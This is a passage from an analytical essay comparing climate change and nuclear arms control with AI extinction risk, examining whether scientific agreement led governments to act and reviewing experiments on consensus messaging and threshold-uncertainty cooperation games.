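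In his January 2026 memorandum, Trump gave only one reason for leaving the UN climate convention, the IPCC and 64 other bodies, which was that belonging to them is "contrary to the interests of the United States" (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). His administration also complained of "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" (JURIST, *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*, 2026). American officials had objected to the UN's AI panel in much the same terms, as a question of who has authority.

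A month later the Environmental Protection Agency dropped its scientific argument for repealing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which was the basis for its emission limits for cars. When it proposed the repeal in 2025, it cited a report that the Department of Energy had commissioned from five contrarian scientists. Courts had rebuked the report and the department's own career scientists had criticized it, according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls the repeal the largest deregulatory action in American history, but the final rule did not rely on the report. The agency argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set emission standards in response to global climate change, according to Pillion's *Trump EPA Dropped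 Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes that the agency relied on no scientific basis.

At the ceremony, Trump said that the 2009 finding had "no basis in fact" and called climate change a scam. His agency was more careful, probably because it expected to defend the rule in court, where judges would ask for evidence. Scientific agreement apparently restricts what officials can argue where someone checks their claims, even if it hardly affects what a president says elsewhere. The agency's legal argument is open to challenge too, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the agency did have this authority.

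In November 2026 Trump falsely claimed in a post that the IPCC had debunked and withdrawn its own science. Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026) suggests he may have been referring to the retirement that May of a worst-case emissions scenario. He was appealing to the authority of a body he had ordered his government to leave. Scientists have to revise their forecasts even when they nearly all agree, and a politician can present any revision as a retraction.

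Countries in international climate negotiations now argue mostly about money and fossil fuels. The 2026 talks failed to produce a general pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Many developing countries also complained of indecision over a proposed $120 billion target to help them adapt.

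Some of these objections about cost and fairness may be excuses, but others are serious. The United States has emitted more greenhouse gas over its history than any other country, and an Indian minister can accept the IPCC's summary and still ask why India should pay to solve a problem that richer countries mostly caused. These objections were already enough to stop the Senate from supporting the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, so they did not really replace scientific doubt. They became more prominent as that doubt became harder to defend.

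### Climate change at the Security Council

Some governments tried to move climate change out of ordinary environmental diplomacy. Britain held the Security Council's first debate on it in April 2007, two months after the "very likely" finding. China, Russia and many developing countries objected that the issue belonged in bodies where every state is represented. In 2011 the president of Nauru, speaking for Pacific island states, compared the danger to nuclear proliferation and terrorism. The council agreed only on a statement that climate change might aggravate existing threats to peace.

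In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a draft UN Security Council resolution asking the secretary-general to make climate risks part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. It did not require anyone to cut emissions. More than 110 countries co-sponsored the draft, and twelve of the council's fifteen members voted for it. China abstained, India voted against it, and Russia vetoed it.

All three had approved the word "unequivocal" four months earlier, and in the council they did not dispute that people were warming the planet. Russia's ambassador said the draft would turn a scientific and economic issue into a political one. India's said that rich countries had not kept their promises of finance and that the climate convention was the proper place for the subject. Countries wary of the council often fear that a harmless first resolution will lead to sanctions or interventions later,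 and these three may have feared that too.

Climate change is therefore close to the case Sears's theory predicts, in which scientists agree that a danger is common to everyone but the great powers still don't treat it that way. But in the vote, governments refused to treat climate change as a matter of security, which doesn't mean they refused to act on it. India and China were building renewable energy on a large scale at the time. A government could have good reasons to keep climate change out of security policy, including those Hobson and Corry give.

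### Did agreement speed anything up?

A little arithmetic helps to explain why so much scientific progress made such a modest difference. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country *c* and would prevent worldwide damage worth *B* if people are causing the warming. Let *p* be the probability that they are, and *s* the country's share of the damage. Acting alone is in its own interest if

*s* × *p* × *B* > *c*.

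Going from "likely" to "extremely likely" raises the minimum value of *p* from 66% to 95% and makes the left side 44% larger. That matters only to a government that was already close to acting. For a country that suffers a tenth of the world's damage, a treaty under which everyone makes similar cuts can make its effort up to ten times as worthwhile, because it also gains from the others' cuts. A lower *c* can also have a large effect, and the IPCC later reported that the unit cost of solar power fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019. Scientists already thought human causation likely in 2001, so after that, cheaper technology and the behavior of other countries probably did more than the IPCC's wording to make cuts attractive.

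The calculation leaves out how governments came to think about *p* and *B* at all. Some scientific agreement was surely necessary, because carbon dioxide is invisible and harmless to breathe at ordinary levels, and nobody would have proposed a treaty on it without climate scientists. Governments did not need full agreement to adopt the 1992 convention, which required little of them, or even Kyoto, which they adopted on a "balance of evidence". Every later agreement came after a firmer finding, but the findings became firmer every few years, so this would have happened even if the findings had no influence.

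The best evidence that scientific agreement speeds action comes from particular decisions. Wirth announced support for binding targets within eight months of the 1995 finding, and the Environmental Protection Agency used the IPCC's work in 2009 to justify limits on car emissions. The Senate blocked the targets, and a later president reversed the agency's decision. European governments ratified Kyoto on the basis of the same reports that were available to Bush. Their voters were more favorable and several of their countries had less coal and oil to defend, so scientific agreement may have enabled them to act where interests already allowed it.

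Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by more than 60% between 1990 and 2025, though Raw Story reports a projected fall for 2026. Emissions would probably have grown more without any climate policy, but governments did not act as though they had accepted that climate change was a threat to humanity.

Scientific agreement seems mainly to have changed the American government's excuse for inaction. This is less certain for the period before about 2005, when organized efforts to cast doubt on the science were strongest. If voters had known in 1997 how far scientists agreed, as Oreskes found a few years later, some senators might have worried more about voting for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. But it passed 95–0, so a great many senators would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

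### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In the climate dispute, the industry that caused the danger funded efforts to cast doubt on it, while most independent scientists warned about it. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found that between 63% and 83% of the global warming projections made by ExxonMobil's scientists were accurate, while the company publicly emphasized uncertainty. Campaigners needed decades and several leaks to establish what the companies knew.

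Some of the warnings about AI come from the heads of the leading companies, so their fears are already public rather than hidden in internal memos. But this also invites the suspicion that the warnings are self-interested, which never made much sense against climatologists. Exposing paid skeptics helped climate scientists somewhat, but a similar campaign would leave much of the dispute about AI unaddressed, because many of the skeptics are independent academics.

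Climate scientists were also explaining something that had already begun, so they could compare the pattern of warming with what the sun, volcanoes and greenhouse gases would each produce, as Santer's chapter did. An equivalent consensus about AI would have to concern an event that has not happened. Climate science offers little reassurance that scientists can reach one, since the IPCC still can't give a firm probability for unprecedented climate catastrophes, such as the collapse of the Atlantic currents, after more than thirty years of work.

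## Did scientists' agreement matter when the danger was nuclear war?

Climate scientists came to agree about a danger that was expensive to remove. Reducing the nuclear danger meant giving up military power, as reducing the danger from AI might. Scientists agreed about the nuclear danger in 1945–46. Nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do to a city, and leading physicists wanted international control, but the great powers failed to agree on it. In the 1980s, scientists argued in public about whether nuclear war would darken and freeze the Earth, but the superpowers still began to cut their arsenals.

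### What the physicists agreed on

In 1944, a year before Hiroshima, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that the atomic bomb would start an arms race unless governments put it under international control. He had little effect, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), and Roosevelt came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. After the war, scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, formed groups to campaign for international control, and about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby.

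They also agreed that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science policy, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need much longer, and most officials shared his confidence. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Officials had preferred Groves's forecast to a fairly accurate one from scientists, which made an arms race look easier to win than it was.

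The scientists' agreement had limits. They disagreed about how much say the military should have in atomic energy at home. They agreed about the bomb's power, but in January 1946 the United States had only about seven bombs, which could destroy cities but not come close to ending humanity. The threat to the species would come from the arsenals that an arms race would produce.

### Two American plans and a Soviet reply

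In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, endorsed a plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had largely drafted for a group of consultants under David Lilienthal. The plan started from the premise that inspection was a weak safeguard, because the same plants can make material for power stations and for bombs, and inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended.

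The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have given the dangerous work to a single international owner, an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and plant involved in making a bomb. Countries could operate safer reactors under license, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that spotting an operation that should not exist is far easier than telling whether a lawful one serves an unlawful purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would start far ahead. The plan relied partly on denaturing, which experts believed at the time would work but doesn't.

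President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, put a survey of the world's uranium near the start, and added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. He argued that speed was necessary because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

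Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

The talks broke down over the veto and whether the controls or the ban should come first. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says that over six months neither side showed any inclination to change its position. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility, and that Baruch at one point gave Gromyko three days to agree. According to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.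 The Soviet Union could still block the principles in the Security Council.

The veto probably mattered less than the order of steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. He thought the order of steps was unfair because the Soviet Union could bargain only with the secrecy of its research and its uranium, and Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

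A better schedule might not have been enough either. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have told the Americans enough about Soviet weapons without Soviet leaders seeing them as a threat to their country's survival. In August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. One of his diplomats told an aide to Baruch that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Many American officials regarded the bomb as their main protection against the Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure would have happened even without some of its causes.

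The scientists influenced the American proposal. Without them, Acheson's committee could hardly have written its plan, and the United States would probably not have offered, even with conditions, to give up the atomic bomb while no other country had one. But their agreement could not make either side trust the other, which is what Sears's theory of rival great powers would predict. Neither government needed scientific doubt as an excuse. The Soviet Union justified its abstention by saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and the United States could say that a ban without inspection was worthless.

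Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because of its military value. A larger nuclear arsenal adds little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A government convinced of the danger might therefore find AI harder to give up than Truman found the bomb.

### The nuclear winter dispute

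In December 1983 the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists published a study of what nuclear war would do to the climate. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) credits Turco with the name "nuclear winter". Black smoke from burning cities would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere and leave the ground dark and cold. The team calculated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15°C and −25°C in wars of several thousand megatons. Even 100 megatons, a small part of either arsenal, might bring months of frost if the bombs fell on cities. Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that humanity could die out, and proposed reducing the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons.

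The team's model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included all three. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they expected summer temperatures over the northern continents to fall by roughly 10°C, which led people to speak of a "nuclear autumn". They saw no real prospect of extinction, and no plausible threshold above which a war would suddenly become a climate disaster. But they thought failed harvests could still endanger a large part of the world's population.

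The size of the effect was hard to settle because errors multiply. The share of direct sunlight that passes through a layer of smoke is

e^(−*τ*),

where *τ*, the optical depth, depends on how much material burns, how much of it becomes smoke that stays in the air, and how strongly each gram of smoke absorbs light. Suppose the best estimates of these three factors give *τ* = 1, so that 37% of the light gets through. If the true value of each factor is one and a half times its estimate, *τ* rises to about 3.4 and only 3% gets through. If each estimate is too high in the same proportion, *τ* falls to 0.3 and 74% gets through. These are invented numbers, but the real uncertainty was of this kind. According to *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), an article in *Nature*, published estimates of the factors allowed anything from comparatively minor effects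 on the climate to massive ones.

Critics attacked Sagan's conduct as well as his numbers. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critic's blog post, quotes George Rathjens of MIT calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*. He opened with Sagan's own rule that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than other claims. The rule is sensible for deciding what to believe, but not for deciding on precautions, which even a small risk can justify.

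The experts agreed more than the newspapers suggested. In *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to a science magazine, Malone objected that 300 scientists from more than 30 countries had resolved the matter in 1985. Their study concluded that hunger after a large nuclear war could kill more people than the bombs did. Thompson and Schneider could accept that conclusion, so the argument was mostly about extinction and how cold it would get.

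Today's science is closer to that common ground than to either extreme. *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2023) cites an estimate that five billion people would die within two years of a full Russian–American war, and reports that most experts consider complete extinction extremely unlikely.

### Did the theory reach the leaders?

Ronald Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no victor, and he compared nuclear winter to a volcanic eruption that had once brought snow in July. Mikhail Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The Pentagon took the hypothesis seriously enough to spend millions of dollars studying it, according to the Independent Institute. The institute had no reason to exaggerate Sagan's influence, since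 its account is hostile to him.

There are good reasons to doubt that the theory changed policy. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before he had heard of it, and he announced his plan for a missile shield seven months before Sagan's team went public. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was possible but very uncertain, and that it strengthened the case for deterrence and the missile shield, which the administration already wanted. American defense officials were also suspicious of Soviet interest in the subject, and paid for a report titled *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure, 1986). Gorbachev also faced a weak economy and the Chernobyl disaster, and his remark in 2000 was a flattering recollection of his own motives.

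The treaties are better evidence. Leaders who feared nuclear winter should have tried to bring the world's total number of warheads below the level that would cause one, which Sagan put at under 1,000. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed only a few percent of the world's warheads. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons still allowed each side 6,000 by its own counting rules. Nuclear winter probably gave both leaders another argument for cuts they already wanted to make.

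Scientific dissent did not prevent the cuts, since the first of these treaties came a year after Thompson and Schneider's reappraisal. It may still have weakened nuclear winter as an argument for much deeper cuts. If scientists had agreed on a threshold of 1,000 warheads, campaigners would have had a number to demand. But the threshold was uncertain, and the negotiators chose limits for military and political reasons.

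### Threats that give humanity an end date

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Yevgeny Uchaev and Artem Kvartalnov of MGIMO University in Moscow offer a deeper explanation for why agreement about a danger is not enough. They argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, because such attempts clash with how modern states understand time. Calling something an existential threat to humanity means that humanity's time may run out, but a system of sovereign states assumes that time goes on indefinitely. Each state can put its own survival first only if everyone takes the world's survival for granted.

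A formula that they use for the risk of nuclear war shows the difference between the two ideas of time. If the chance of war is *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the risk of nuclear war stays at 1% a year, it adds up to 63.4% over a century and eventually approaches certainty, so a world with nuclear weapons cannot last indefinitely. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a fifth every year, the total risk over all time is only about 5%, and states may be able to live with the bomb forever.

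Uchaev and Kvartalnov expect people who accept that humanity's time is finite to try to limit sovereignty, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan did. They expect officials who have to work within the existing system to "eternalize" the threat, or reinterpret it as compatible with an endless future. Some do this by denying that nuclear war would be catastrophic, and others by trusting in a technical solution such as Reagan's missile shield. They find the same tendency in the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. On their account, a government may accept the scientists' facts about a danger and still be unable to treat it as a threat to humanity, because doing so would call the government's own independence into question.

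The theory helps to explain why the 1946 plans were so radical and why they attracted so little lasting support among officials. It may also explain why the campaign behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons emphasizes law and suffering over extinction, and asks states to give up less of their sovereignty. However, mistrust explains the events of 1946 at least as well, since Stalin had reason to reject foreign inspectors whatever his view of time. The theory is also hard to refute, because both a proposal to limit sovereignty and a refusal to limit it can be read as confirmation. And Sears classed nuclear winter as a threat that the great powers did accept, so even the failure that Uchaev and Kvartalnov want to explain is open to dispute.

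Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, attributes the obstacle to national identity. He argues that nuclear powers have come to see the weapons as part of who they are, so disarmament threatens that identity even where it would make them safer. He thinks they will protect humanity only once they see doing so as part of their own national security. National identity could hardly have been the obstacle in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb, but it may help explain why disarmament became harder later.

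### What two cases can show

The table places the two episodes by whether scientists agreed and whether governments took major joint steps to limit the weapons.

| | Governments acted | Governments did not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists agreed** | | Atomic control, 1945–46 |
| **Scientists disagreed** | Nuclear winter, 1983–91 (arms cuts, probably for other reasons) | |

The failure of 1946 shows that agreement among scientists does not guarantee action, and the treaties of 1987 and 1991 show that a public scientific dispute does not make action impossible. But two cases chosen for their contrast cannot show that disagreement makes no difference. It might, for example, halve the chance of an international agreement.

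Relations between the great powers fit the outcomes better than scientific opinion does, since they were getting worse in 1946 and improving after 1985. But much else had changed in those forty years. By then, governments had satellites that could count missiles, both sides had far more weapons than they could use, and Gorbachev was a very different leader from Stalin. To isolate the effect of disagreement, one would have to change only what people hear from scientists.

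## What do experiments show about expert disagreement and cooperation?

Experimenters can isolate the effect of disagreement by randomly choosing what each person hears from scientists. If disagreement blocks action by shaping belief, people who read that experts agree should become more worried and more willing to support costly measures. Most of these experiments concern climate change, and participants become slightly more worried but hardly more supportive. Other experimenters pay people to avoid a shared loss, to test whether they still cooperate when nobody knows how much restraint is enough.

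### Telling people that scientists agree

Many later studies build on an experiment by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. They asked 1,104 Americans to estimate what share of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change, and to rate their own beliefs, worry and support for action from 0 to 100. Most participants then saw the consensus presented in words, as a pie chart or as a metaphor, while a control group did not. Everyone then answered the questions again. The average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67% to 80%. Belief in climate change, belief that people cause it, and worry about it each rose by about four points. Support for action rose by 1.7 points, to 76.9.

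Some of that rise may come from answering the same question twice, so the comparison with the control group is more informative. Van der Linden's team think perceived agreement is a "gateway belief": it changes what people believe and how much they worry, and these in turn change what they support. Their coefficients make it possible to trace the effect through each step. The message raised perceived agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group. Multiplying along every path from perceived agreement to support, and adding the results, gives about 0.04 points of support for each point of perceived agreement:

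12.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.5.

The message therefore raised support by about half a point out of 100. If the effect stays proportional, even raising someone's estimate of scientific agreement from 50% to 100% would add only about two points. But support started high, so it had limited room to rise.

Critics question whether perceived agreement causes the later changes. Researchers randomly assigned people to read the message, but the links from belief and worry to support rest on correlations, so something else could have influenced both. The Cultural Cognition Project, a group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk, doubts that Americans are divided by their views of what scientists think. It compares climate change with evolution. Americans split about evenly when asked whether they believe in evolution, but the division disappears when they are asked what scientists understand the evidence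 to be. On this view, people can know what scientists think and still answer according to which side they are on. Landrum and Slater also point to experiments in which some audiences found consensus messages less credible or shifted their views in the opposite direction.

Van der Linden's team found no such backlash. Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats, perhaps because they started with lower estimates of expert agreement. *The gateway belief model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, found the same sequence of changes. This makes a chance result unlikely but does not fully answer the objection about causation.

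In the broadest test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) assigned 10,527 people to three groups. The first read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second also read that 88% agree it is a crisis. The third read an unrelated control message. They expressed each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the answers.

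The 97% message substantially increased perceived agreement (*d* = 0.47). The average reader of the message perceived more agreement than about 68% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effects were much smaller on belief in climate change (0.06), belief in its human cause (0.10) and worry (0.05). For support for public action, *d* was 0.02, which puts the average reader above about 51% of the control group. The margin of error runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so the message may have had a small effect on support, but not a large one.

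Also telling participants that 88% of experts see a crisis made no further difference to their worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, and that participants already had a fairly accurate idea of the figure. The participants were online volunteers, and 68% of them had university degrees. The national samples ranged from 9 people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany, so the results for individual countries mean little. But the overall pattern matches earlier meta-analyses, which found a clear effect on perceived agreement and an effect of roughly 0.1 on beliefs and worry. One of them found no effect on support for action.

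These results count against the idea that visible agreement would quickly produce public demand for costly measures. They are weaker evidence about slow effects, because participants read one message for a minute or two, whereas voters hear about climate science for decades from both trusted and distrusted sources. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that a campaign with many exposures would achieve more. It may, but the effect would have to be much larger to matter for policy.

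### Telling people that scientists disagree

News of scientific dissent may affect public support more than news of agreement. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how far scientists agreed. Hearing about even a small skeptical minority made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among those who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume scientists are nearly unanimous until they hear otherwise. They conclude that a stronger consensus will not raise support unless the skeptics become almost silent.

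If this holds for AI, greater agreement among researchers is unlikely to change public opinion, because they are nowhere near unanimous on extinction. But people do not always assume that scientists agree. Van der Linden's respondents had heard people argue about climate change for years, and their initial guesses of scientific agreement on it averaged 67%. People may assume that scientists agree on unfamiliar problems but disagree on famous ones. Extinction from AI is probably famous after the warnings and denials of September 2026, so another dissenter may do less damage than dissent did in the experiment.

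*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others read that 63% did. Participants' own beliefs shifted with the agreement they perceived. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes two further experiments, in which misinformation lowered perceived agreement, which in turn lowered worry and support. Van der Linden told PsyPost that it is less predictable which beliefs or emotions misinformation will change. The two experiments are hard to compare because in one, even the control group had first read a consensus message.

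Together, these studies support the belief route in one respect, by showing that dissent can lower people's belief in a danger and their support for action. But they measure support for policies in general, while the action called for in the extinction warning would be much more expensive than most environmental rules.

### What happens when the subject is AI

Experiments on AI have mostly varied the argument or the harm rather than how many experts agree. An informal series of polls by AI Impacts, the group behind the best-known survey of AI researchers, comes closest to testing the effect of visible disagreement. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again.

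In the polls that listed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3%. Showing people objections alongside a warning therefore seems to have been enough to reverse its effect.

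The argument from expert opinion did worst. It said that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but the participants' median estimate was already 11% and their average was 24%. One reader of the results offered the plausible explanation that many participants may have lowered their answers toward the experts' figure. If so, accurately reporting what AI researchers think could make the public less worried. Consensus messages about climate change correct an underestimate of how many scientists agree that people are causing it, whereas on AI the experts' typical estimate of the danger may be lower than the public's own.

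The polls were small and casual, and some of the answers look like noise. AI Impacts included a control text that presented AI's contribution to music as if it were a threat to humanity, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. The answer format also affected how often people changed their answers, since it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice.

The Harvard event of March 2026 had a different result. Nate Soares, co-author of the book warning of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after. The median estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from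 the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, near the maximum. A 2023 national poll had found 70% agreement with the same statement.

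Counterarguments did not reverse the effect here, perhaps because Soares could answer them or because they came from a moderator rather than a rival expert. But the evidence is weak. The audience was self-selected, about half did not complete both surveys, and there was no control group. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. People who had just listened to Soares for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree with him, though the survey was anonymous.

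Even if AI researchers agreed about extinction risk, people might also find the subject unappealing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. They report that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. They attribute this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth, and being unable to connect extinction with their own lives.

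*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* tests messages about scientific consensus on AI's benefits rather than its risks. In two experiments, the messages increased perceived agreement among scientists. This led to more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope, which in turn increased support for AI research. People evidently use scientific agreement as a guide to AI, as they do for climate change, and it can encourage support for developing the technology as well as for restraining it.

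### Officials learn less readily than students

Officials might respond to scientists differently from the people in these surveys, since evaluating evidence is part of their job. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied this question in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, they recruited 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators and eight of them heads of delegation. Each policymaker gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100, then saw a summary of climate models' forecasts for a particular path of emissions and gave new probabilities for that path. The researchers repeated the experiment with 140 European business students.

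Only 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly, while 61% moved toward them and 18% did not move. On average, they gave more weight to their previous opinions than to the models. The students started with similar opinions but ended closer to the forecasts. Negotiators moved less than the other policymakers at the conference. They may not have wanted to depart from their country's position, or they may have let their own political forecasts influence their answers instead of taking the path of emissions as given.

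The researchers also varied how they showed the forecasts. Some participants saw only the average and the range that covered 90% of the models, while others also saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the dots generally gave answers closer to the science, so seeing how much the models differed did not make them dismiss the forecasts. This is only weak evidence about how officials react when scientists accuse one another of exaggeration, because participants saw differences between models, not disputes between scientists.

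In their initial answers, the policymakers gave a median estimate of 8% for the chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The conference nevertheless adopted a goal of keeping it "well below 2°C". Officials can endorse a target that they privately expect to miss, so changing their beliefs may not change the agreements they sign.

### A catastrophe with a hidden threshold

Even governments that believe in a danger have to agree on where to stop. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem with a game played for real money. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The chips represented cuts in emissions, but the students did not know this. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target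 and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

A simplified version shows the players' incentives. Suppose that each unit a player gives returns 0.05 to each of the ten players, and that a catastrophe takes 15 from each player if the total given falls short of a threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, each can give 15. A player who gives nothing instead saves 15 but loses 0.75 in returns, and also loses 15 to the catastrophe because the total falls to 135. The arrangement is stable because quitting leaves that player 0.75 worse off.

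Now suppose that the threshold lies anywhere between 100 and 200 with equal chance. Within that range, an extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a hundred, so its value to the giver is

0.05 + 15/100 = 0.20.

A player who gives a unit loses 1 and gets back only 0.20, so a self-interested player gives nothing. But all ten players gain 0.20 from each unit, for a total of 2, so everyone would be better off if everyone gave.

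In the real game, each player's first ten chips cost only €0.10 each, so cooperation was cheaper than in this example. When the threshold was 150 and the loss €15, eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the other two, a single student gave far less than promised. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group succeeded, and groups gave 77 chips on average, about half as many as when players knew the threshold. Making the loss uncertain as well changed little.

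Students who did not know the threshold set higher targets, proposing 166 chips on average, but 82% of them then gave less than they had pledged. They later said they had used their proposals to encourage others to give. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate negotiations, where governments announced a limit of 2°C and then pledged too little to stay within it. The cost of giving up fossil fuels could also explain the governments' behavior.

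Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how far scientists would have to narrow the range. If *R* is its width, an extra unit is worth giving as long as

0.05 + 15/*R* > 1,

which means that *R* has to be less than about 15.8. They tested this prediction with five ranges, all centered on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
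|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 and seem to come from the same games, so they are not a separate confirmation. The three other ranges are new, and cooperation changes about where the theory predicts. With a width of 10, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance. With a width of 20, no group escaped. In this game, narrowing the range has almost no effect until it is already narrow, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that gradual scientific progress will steadily improve cooperation.

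Real negotiators meet repeatedly and learn as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player chose how much of $40 to contribute, and would lose 90% of the rest if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

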